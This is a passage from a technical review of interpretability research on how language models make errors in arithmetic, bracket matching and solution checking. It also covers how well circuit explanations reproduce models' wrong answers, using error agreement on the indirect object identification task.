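| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | about 100% |
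| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | about 100% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | about 100% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | about 100% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | about 100% |

Rai and colleagues boosted the same heads regardless of how many parentheses the line needed, and the models remained almost perfect on lines needing one or two. If the boost had only made the token for four more likely, it would have ruined those answers, so the boosted heads must carry information about the right number. This is good evidence that the sound mechanisms exist. The evidence that unreliable components cause the errors is weaker, because the researchers never weakened those components. They also couldn't explain GPT-2 Small's results, since it has as many heads that are accurate on four parentheses as GPT-2 Medium does.

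### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama-3-8B, complete short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They traced the answers mainly to neurons in the middle and later feed-forward layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the correct answers.

Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Many of these heuristics each add a little to the score of 158, so the model can reach that answer without any single neuron computing it. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type. On problems where a heuristic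 applied, switching off all the neurons of that type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

Nikankin and colleagues analyze errors in much less depth. They compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The ones it got wrong had a larger number of relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The researchers conclude that the model fails mainly because it promotes the right answer too weakly.

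That may be right, but they measured only the support for the right answer, and the model's choice also depends on the scores of competing answers. The invented scores below show two ways the model could answer 148 instead of 158.

| | Score of 158 | Score of 148 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 8 | 158 |
| Too little support for the right answer | 7 | 8 | 148 |
| Too much support for a wrong answer | 10 | 11 | 148 |

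Nikankin and colleagues' measure would detect the fault in the second row but not the one in the third, which is the kind Rai and colleagues propose. Also recording the score of the wrong answer the model gave would help distinguish the two faults.

### Looking only one digit ahead

Addition is awkward for a model that writes numbers from left to right, because carries move from right to left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models deal with this by looking only one column ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 293, a model following this rule adds the hundreds, 1 + 2 = 3, and checks the tens. These add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so there is a carry only if the units produce one. The rule ignores the units and guesses between 3 and 4. (The correct sum is 402.)

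The researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, on 100 sums of each of five kinds.

| Example | Total of the tens digits | Carry into the hundreds | First digit right, Mistral | First digit right, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | No | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 | 5 | No | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 | 9 | Yes | 77% | 81% |
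| 256 + 142 | 9 | No | 71% | 86% |

The last row is the most informative. No column in 256 + 142 produces a carry, so a general difficulty with carrying would not explain errors there. Such a difficulty would cause errors on sums like 252 + 163, where the models made almost none.

The rule identifies the risky sums well, but it predicts only 50% accuracy on them and the models scored 71–86%, so the models must get some information from the units. A probe could read the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time while the model was writing the first digit, which is poor but better than the 10% expected from guessing. A further test would use tens digits that add up to 9 and vary the units. If the models have a rough idea of the units, they should do well on 141 + 251 and 149 + 259, where the units add up to 2 and 18, and worse on 145 + 254 and 145 + 255, where they add up to 9 and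 10.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers, close to the 95–98% that the models achieved. But their calculation treats every total from 0 to 18 as equally likely. A total of 9 comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the rule actually predicts 95%. With k numbers, up to ten, the carry from the units can be as large as k − 1. For random digits, this gives

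expected accuracy on the first digit = 1 − (k − 1)/20

or 85% for four numbers. After seeing one worked example, Gemma scored about 91% on these sums and Mistral about 81%. The rule therefore captures the decline roughly, without matching either model exactly.

Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits in one token and got almost all of the sums in the table right. It made similar mistakes on six-digit numbers, which need two tokens, when a carry started beyond the next column. The study didn't intervene on any of the models. It reports how often the digits were right but not which wrong digits the models wrote. The rule predicts those too: a wrong first digit should be 3 for 147 + 255 and 4 for 256 + 142.

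### Checking that the numbers match

Models can also fail when they check a sum someone else has worked out. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models short solutions to word problems and asked whether the reasoning was valid. A correct solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The researchers changed 13 to 16 in the equation, in the final answer or in both. A model scored a point only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct one.

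| Where the error was | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 61% | 99% | 88% | 90% |
| Final answer only | 59% | 99% | 86% | 89% |
| Both, with the same wrong number | 12% | 3% | 12% | 41% |

All the models did these sums perfectly when asked to complete the equation, but they mostly accepted a wrong sum as long as the final answer repeated it. The researchers traced this to what they call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond to whether the digits of the sum and the final answer match. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they replaced the attention patterns of six such heads with patterns from a solution where the two numbers differed, and the model then detected many more of the repeated errors. They used six randomly chosen heads as a control. But they also multiplied the new patterns by about three,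 so the heads' normal influence may be smaller than this result suggests.

Probes could read the correct sum reliably only in higher layers, after the comparison. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore suggest that the models check the solution before they finish calculating the sum. Results across models give this explanation mixed support. The correct sum was partly readable in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, which caught the most repeated errors, but also in those of Qwen2.5-Math, which caught the fewest.

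For a more direct test, the researchers made the correct sum available earlier. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they took the hidden state at the first digit of the equation's result in layer 22 and added it to the state at the second digit in layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points, with no marked loss on errors in the equation alone. The gain was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Which errors resemble a pupil's bug

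The consistency check is a lot like a bug. A pupil might check 5 + 8 = 16 by making sure they had copied the 16 correctly into the answer. Anyone who knew the pupil checked this way could predict exactly which faulty solutions the pupil would accept. A bug library for addition would probably not include this fault, however, because it is in the checking.

The one-digit lookahead is also a faulty version of a correct procedure, because it doesn't follow a carry all the way from the units. It predicts which sums will go wrong and what the wrong digit will be. Unlike a proper bug, though, it can only guess the answer when the next column adds up to 9. The models do better on those sums than its guesses would, so some other process must also affect their answers.

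The other two explanations don't resemble bugs. A collection of heuristics has no single procedure to edit. In Rai and colleagues' explanation, the models have components that can do the task but don't influence the output enough, which is almost the opposite of Repair Theory, in which a pupil lacks a step and has to improvise.

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Llama-3-8B appears in both arithmetic studies, but Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that fit in one token, so the lookahead problem didn't arise. A group of heuristic neurons could also behave like a lookahead rule on longer numbers. The rule would be more convenient for an overseer because it flags risky sums without access to the model's internals.

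### Repairing errors with RESCUE

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed RESCUE, a method that searches for the source of a group of errors and then retrains only that part of the model. They applied it to Qwen3-8B and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that makes the 9.11 error. RESCUE edits rows of the weight matrices in the feed-forward networks and does not change the attention heads.

The researchers first had Gemini 3.1 Pro correct the model's wrong solutions with as few changes as possible. RESCUE then keeps the weights fixed and looks for rows to switch off that make the corrected solutions more likely without spoiling answers that were already right. It refines this selection by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and good reasoning in the model's new attempts, and switches unnecessary selections back on. Finally, it trains the rows still selected, about 1.4–1.5%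 of the candidates, on the corrected solutions.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| **After repairing mathematics errors** | | |
| Problems in the repair set | 0% → 53.5% | 6% → 75.5% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 80% → 91% | 73% → 77% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 75% → 78% | 48% → 47% |
| Average of eight other benchmarks | 66.6% → 66.6% | 62.4% → 61.3% |
| **After repairing medical errors** | | |
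| Questions in the repair set | 3% → 78.5% | 0% → 81% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 59% → 60% | 59% → 59% |
| Average of eight other benchmarks | 66.6% → 66.8% | 62.4% → 59.8% |

Scores on the repair sets overstate how well the repairs work, because the sets apparently include the examples used to find and train the rows. Those examples made up three-quarters of each set, so a repair that worked only on them could still score 75%. The medical repairs seem to have generalised poorly, since accuracy on the full benchmark hardly changed.

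The repairs also had more side effects on Llama than on Qwen. After the medical repair, Llama's scores fell on all eight other benchmarks. After the mathematics repair, its accuracy on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 73% to 68%. When the researchers repaired five types of error in succession, Llama's score on MATH-500 fell from 48% to 42%. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a standard method, did much more damage in one case, lowering Llama's GSM8K score from 73% to 50%. On Qwen, LoRA reached 88%, three points behind RESCUE, without locating any errors.

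### Why a successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis

In the invented example, adding 2 to the score of 158 corrects the answer whether the fault was too little support for 158 or too much for 148, so the repair can't show which fault was present. The same doubt applies to the multiplication feature that Zhao and colleagues silenced.

Different repairs can also work equally well. In Pythia-6.9b, Rai and colleagues found two sets of four attention heads, with no heads in common, and boosting either set raised accuracy on the parentheses task to about 100%. An overseer who found only one set might wrongly conclude that those four heads caused the error.

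RESCUE has the same problem, because Liu and colleagues define an error circuit as a small set of units whose suppression corrects the errors. By this definition, a component that holds back the right answer counts as part of the error circuit, even if it works normally and the fault is elsewhere.

One example from RESCUE shows how little diagnosis a repair needs. Parker buys a string trimmer for $100 and a leaf blower for twice as much, each with 20% off. The model takes $20 off both prices. It may have read 20% as $20, or calculated 20% of the first price and used that amount twice. If the trimmer cost $150 and the leaf blower $300, the first bug would give $280 for the leaf blower and the second $270, while the correct price is $240. RESCUE trains the model on the corrected calculation in either case, so a successful repair wouldn't show which bug the model had.

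Some of the improvement may have little to do with the errors that RESCUE located. Repairing medical errors raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 80% to 86%, a gain more than half as large as the one from repairing mathematics errors. LoRA training on the medical examples raised it to 85%. Both kinds of training may have raised the score by teaching the model to write short solutions and state its final answer clearly.

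### Better tests of a diagnosis

A basic control is to make a change of the same size elsewhere. Liu and colleagues did this for four narrow types of mathematics error by starting their search from ten random sets of rows. Switching off the resulting rows gave average accuracies of 0–13.5%, compared with 90–95% for RESCUE's rows. This is good evidence that the choice of rows matters. But they didn't retrain the random sets, so it's unclear how much of the final improvement depended on choosing the right rows.

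A diagnosis should also hold when the wording changes. The researchers had Gemini reword problems of ten types, keeping the names, numbers and solutions the same. Switching off the rows found with the original wording still raised accuracy in every case, by an average of 46 points for Llama but only 15 for Qwen. On one type of problem, where Qwen has to work backwards from a misleading premise, switching off the rows raised accuracy from 2% to 93% with the original wording, but only from 28% to 42% with the new wording. Much of the effect of switching off those rows apparently depended on how the original problems were phrased.

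Another test is to cause the error in a model that normally answers correctly, as Sandoval did with the 9.11 error. Rai and colleagues could try this with Llama2-7b, which always closes three parentheses correctly. If unreliable components cause it to fail with four parentheses, boosting those components should also make it fail with three, and their scores should predict which wrong token it writes.

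The intervention on Qwen2.5-1.5B's checking suggests a more specific test. Researchers could take a correct solution, in which 5 + 8 = 13 and Jane has 13 apples, and add the hidden state from a problem whose sum is 14. The model should reject the correct solution if the intervention makes it compare the written number with its own calculation, but still accept it if the intervention only pushes the model towards the right verdict.

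## Testing whether an explanation reproduces the model's errors

One way to test an explanation of how a model does a task is to run the explanation on questions the model gets wrong and check whether it gives the same wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Most of the circuits they tested reproduced the model's right answers far better than its wrong ones.

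### Predicting the right name

Their main example is a well-known circuit for indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. Of the two names, the model gives the right one the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

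The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each at one kind of position in the sentence. Some heads detect that John has already occurred. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from John, and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they read. Eight backup heads take over if researchers ablate the main name movers.

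To test the circuit, researchers ablate every head outside it. With mean ablation, they replace each head's output with its average over sentences that have the same template but three distinct names. With resample ablation, they use the output from one such sentence. With optimal ablation, they train a fixed replacement that keeps the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits found by three automated methods. ACDC checks the connections between components one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Edge Pruning trains a switch for each connection and penalises switches that are left on.

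### Correct agreement and error agreement

For each sentence x, let m(x) be the model's answer, c(x) the circuit's answer and y(x) the right answer. Zhang and colleagues compare the circuit with the model separately on the sentences that the model gets right and those it gets wrong:

correct agreement = P(c(x) = m(x), given that m(x) = y(x))

error agreement = P(c(x) = m(x), given that m(x) ≠ y(x))

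gap = correct agreement − error agreement

On 100,000 test sentences, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name 884 times. The table gives the results under mean ablation. The average score, which resembles the usual measure of a circuit, is the right name's average lead over the wrong one in the circuit, as a percentage of its lead in the model. (Both leads are measured from a baseline in which the circuit is empty.)

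| Circuit | Average score | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% | 85.5 |
| EAP-IG | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% | 86.9 |

Only two names are possible answers, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors must have given the right name. The published circuit did this for 85% of the sentences that the model got wrong. On average, the ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. EAP-IG reproduced the most errors, but its circuit has 6,498 connections, compared with 402 for ACDC and about 260 for Edge Pruning. The extra connections probably account for some of its advantage.

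### How overall agreement hides the missing errors

Someone who looked only at how often the circuit and the model agree would hardly notice this problem. If e is the model's error rate, then

overall agreement = (1 − e) × correct agreement + e × error agreement

In a separate test on 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 errors, so e was 0.87%. The published circuit had a correct agreement of 99.34% and an error agreement of 14.22%, which gives the following counts.

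| | Model right | Model wrong | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit agrees | 25,605 | 32 | 25,637 |
| Circuit disagrees | 170 | 193 | 363 |
| Total | 25,775 | 225 | 26,000 |

The circuit agrees with the model on 25,637 of 26,000 prompts, or 98.6%. Reproducing all of the model's errors that the circuit misses would raise this by only 0.7 points. A program that always gave the right name would score higher than the circuit, at 99.1%, although it would reproduce none of the model's errors.

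Comparing error rates doesn't reveal the problem either, because the rates are similar. The circuit chose the wrong name 202 times (170 + 32) and the model 225 times, but they were both wrong on only 32 sentences.

### Earlier warnings about averages

Wang and colleagues originally judged their circuit by how much higher it scored the right name than the wrong one, on average. The full model's average was 3.56. The circuit's differed from this by 0.46, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

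Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the score for individual sentences and found that the circuit matched the model on average but not in many single cases. Changing the ablation method could also push the score above 100% or below zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that very poor scores on single prompts can result from how researchers normalise them, even when the circuit's output is fairly close to the model's. Agreement avoids this problem because it measures only whether the circuit and the model give the same answer.

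*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which three circuits differed most from their models. For the name circuit, many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggested that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. They compared the probabilities of all possible next words, so a large difference did not always mean that the circuit and the model chose different names. A third circuit, for completing a range of years, did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

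Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six known circuits. The circuits built by hand met the criteria for a circuit, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. These studies gave good reason to distrust averages, but they did not measure how much of the disagreement between explanation and model occurs on the model's errors.

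### Why circuits lose the errors

Some circuits may fail to reproduce the model's errors because the methods used to find them favour right answers. But circuits found by the three automated methods also failed to reproduce most of the errors, even though those methods try to match the model's probabilities whether its answer is right or wrong.

Errors may still have too little influence on the search because they are rare. The model got only 135 of the 13,000 sentences in the search data wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested small models on multiple-choice science questions, where errors are common. Gemma-2 2B got 430 of the 1,119 questions in the search data wrong. On test questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma's connections reproduced 80% of Gemma's right answers but only 54% of its wrong ones, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

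They also tried giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search on the name task. Average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The gain isn't worth the loss at the model's usual error rate, because in 10,000 typical sentences the circuit would reproduce about 24 more errors but about 760 fewer correct answers. Searching with 500 errors and 500 correct answers had a similar effect, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

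The results also depend on the ablation method. Under resample ablation, the published circuit reproduced 41% of the model's errors, up from 15%, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91%. Resampling brings in information from an unrelated sentence, so the circuit may have matched some of the extra errors by chance. Optimal ablation preserved nearly all the correct answers but only 10% of the errors.

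Small margins are a more promising explanation. When a model is wrong, its top two answers often have similar scores, so a small disturbance can reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer that had nearly the same margin. On the harder science questions, a Llama-3.1-8B circuit with 2% of the connections had a correct agreement of 80.0% overall but only 46.7% on the matched questions. That is below its error agreement of 54.9%, so margins can account for the whole gap here. On an easier set of questions, Gemma-2 circuits of several sizes still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching.

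Under mean ablation, margins explain very little of the published name circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. On sentences matched by margin, the circuit reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. If ablation only added random noise to close decisions, the circuit should still reproduce at least half of the errors, so it must favour the right name. This fits Rai and colleagues' view that models can have sound mechanisms that other components outweigh. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the ablation method, since the gap between the two rates on matched sentences was 80 points with mean ablation and 31 with resampling.

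### A circuit that reproduces errors as well as correct answers

The gap does not always appear. In the docstring task, a four-layer model reads the start of a Python function and its documentation, then has to choose the next argument in the list from 14 names. It gets 35% of the prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

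However, this circuit isn't a good copy of the model, since it gave a different answer on about a third of the prompts in both groups. The result also depends on the ablation. Under optimal ablation, the circuit's agreement with the model rose to 90% on prompts the model answered correctly and fell to 60% on prompts it got wrong, so the usual gap returned. A gap can also shrink because a circuit gets worse. For the published docstring circuit, the gap fell from 41 points with mean ablation to 8 with resampling, mostly because agreement on correctly answered prompts dropped from 77% to 47%.

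### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 Small that the published name circuit lacks. They considered restoring any attention head at any of 25 kinds of position, which gave 3,574 possible additions. Their search added those that reproduced the most errors, but penalized size and any drop in correct agreement of more than half a point. The final circuit had 63 additions.

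They tested it on the 26,000 sentences described above, which were not used in the search. The last two columns show how many wrong names each circuit chose and how many of those errors the model also made.

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Wrong answers | Shared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 99.34% | 14.2% | 202 | 32 |
| With a fixed push towards the repeated name | 98.93% | 20.4% | about 322 | 46 |
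| With the 63 additions | 98.93% | 75.1% | 445 | 169 |

A circuit can reproduce more errors just by choosing the repeated name more often, and the fixed push controls for this. At the same correct agreement, the fixed push recovered only 14 extra errors, while the additions recovered 137. In another control, random additions with a similar structure gave error agreements between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. Adding any heads therefore helps somewhat, but the choice of heads matters much more. Under resample ablation, the additions also raised error agreement from 41% to 61% and correct agreement from 91% to 98%.

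The extended circuit accounts for the model's errors much better than the original, but it predicts too many errors. It chose the wrong name 445 times, almost twice as often as the model, and the model made only 38% of those errors. It is also more than three times as large, with about 88 head outputs per sentence instead of 26. In a check on 5,200 new sentences, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow.

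### Two routes to the wrong name

An attention head computes vectors called queries and keys from the hidden states, and reads most from the earlier positions whose keys best match the query at its current position. Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 newly reproduced errors to two routes, one that changes the name movers' queries and one that changes their keys.

One of their examples is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 Small completes with Courtney instead of Sara. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, the bone, and this changes what the inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney". The inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from Courtney less effectively. To test this route, the researchers inserted only the changed part of the inhibition heads' output into the name movers' queries in the published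 circuit. This alone made the circuit produce the wrong name for 120 of the 137 sentences.

The other route begins with five heads in the first layer, which change how the model represents the right name and therefore change the name's key. The name movers then read less from the name and a negative name mover reads more, both of which favour the wrong name. Inserting only these keys into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while inserting keys from other positions reproduced none. At least 18 errors must be in both counts, because 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137. Wang and colleagues had left these keys out of their analysis, reasoning that a name so early in the sentence would carry little information about the task.

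Zhang and colleagues also tested the object's influence by changing it to "snack". They ran the altered sentence separately and took from it only what the restored heads read at the object's position. The circuit still processed the original sentence, with the same attention to each word. With this change, it gave the right name for 107 of the 137 sentences. When the researchers repeated the test but kept the inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values, 68 of these corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passed through the inhibition heads, but some did not.

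This is good evidence that the object affects the circuit's choice of name, though it doesn't show which property of a bone matters. Trying several replacement words would help, including the romantic objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found troublesome. An easier check, which doesn't require the circuit, is to change "bone" to "snack" in the prompt and run the full model. If the explanation is right, the model should often choose Sara.

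Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found another object that seems to matter. GPT-2 Small failed on 42 of 45 sentences in which someone gives away "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with other objects. The internal feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggests that the model confused the word's two meanings. But removing the feature didn't help, as the model then got two of the 45 sentences right, compared with three before. In four repeats with newly generated sentences, a different feature had the strongest association with failure each time.

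These failures may differ in kind from Zhang and colleagues' errors. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and counted anything except the right name as a failure, so a continuation such as "the" would count. The model failed 20% of the time by this measure, compared with under 1% when it has to choose between the two names.

### How to report the comparison

Zhang and colleagues recommend a procedure that researchers can follow for any circuit, as long as the task has a definite set of possible answers:

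1. Run the full model on every prompt and separate the prompts it gets right from those it gets wrong. Keep these two groups the same for every circuit, circuit size and ablation method.
2. For each prompt that the model gets wrong, count agreement only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer.
3. Report correct agreement, error agreement and the gap between them. If the model makes no errors, only correct agreement has a value.
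4. If there are more than two possible answers, also report how often the circuit is wrong on the prompts that the model gets wrong. This separates right answers from different wrong ones.
5. Repeat the comparison for a range of circuit sizes chosen in advance, and plot the two kinds of agreement separately. Include an empty circuit as a control.
6. State which data the test used, how many prompts each group contains, how large the circuit is and which ablation method was applied.

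As an example of step 4, suppose a model answers 100 prompts incorrectly. The circuit gives the same wrong answer on 45 of them, a different wrong answer on 15, and the right answer on 40, so error agreement is 45%.

The details of the last step can change the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons matter, but apparently not because they carry information about a particular city. Specifying exactly which connections the circuit keeps is also important. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only the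 selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 points.

The number of errors matters as much as the percentages, because a percentage based on few errors is imprecise. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks because the models made only seven and five errors on the test questions. If a circuit reproduced four of seven errors, the 95% interval for its error agreement would run from 18% to 90%. Estimating error agreement to within five points can take nearly 400 errors, or more than 40,000 sentences at GPT-2 Small's error rate. Collecting that many errors is easy with generated sentences about Mary and John, but not with hard research problems.

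### Why an explanation of errors must reproduce them

Error agreement requires a circuit to reproduce the model's exact wrong answers, just as Brown and VanLehn required a bug to reproduce the exact digits of a pupil's wrong answers. If a pupil answers 305 − 148 with 243, neither a program that gives the correct 157 nor one that gives 257 explains the error. A mismatch is harder to excuse with a model, because a pupil may have slipped, but a fixed model that always takes its top-scoring answer should give the same answer every time.

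Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 Small gets the name right, so their explanation can reasonably leave out the rare failures. Their circuit can still predict some errors. It relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so they wrote passages in which both names occur twice, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name instead.

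But the objection doesn't help explain an error that the circuit fails to reproduce. At most, the failure suggests that the cause is outside the circuit, and even that is uncertain because the ablation itself may have corrected the error.

### Why reproducing errors is not enough

A circuit or program can have high error agreement without explaining anything. The whole network, treated as a circuit, reproduces all of its own errors. On the name task, a program that always chose the repeated name would have 100% error agreement and zero correct agreement. The circuit's size and both kinds of agreement therefore matter.

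When a circuit reproduces a model's wrong answer, the match is much stronger evidence if many wrong answers were possible. Suppose the model and the circuit are both wrong, for unrelated reasons. On the name task, they will still match every time, because only one wrong answer is possible. If all wrong answers were equally likely, they would match about 8% of the time on the docstring task, which has 13 wrong answers, and about 1% of the time on Zhang and colleagues' subtraction task, which has 100 possible numbers.

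Correcting the circuit's output can also improve its agreement with the model. For a small Qwen model on the harder science questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed amount to the circuit's score for each answer option. This raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3% on held-out questions. The circuit had evidently lost some of the model's general preference for certain options. The correction restores that preference but doesn't show which part of the model produces it.

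Even if an explanation agreed perfectly with the model, other explanations would still be possible, just as two procedures for subtraction can give identical answers. In a very small network, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that replicated the network's behaviour without error. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five larger models. The circuits had different connections, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed anything different, so some differences between circuits may not matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, concludes that its own circuits, which varied with seven choices in the analysis, were not interchangeable.

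The problem may be worse for errors than for confident correct answers. Yavuz also studied questions that need two facts, such as one about The Lion King whose answer is Scar. Changing 12 neurons often made three small models give the intermediate answer, Simba, instead. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, either of two separate groups among the 12 neurons could reverse the model's preference on its own. Such groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had only a small lead, but in 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming. If it holds, several different circuits could often reproduce the same wrong answer, because a model's errors tend to have small leads.
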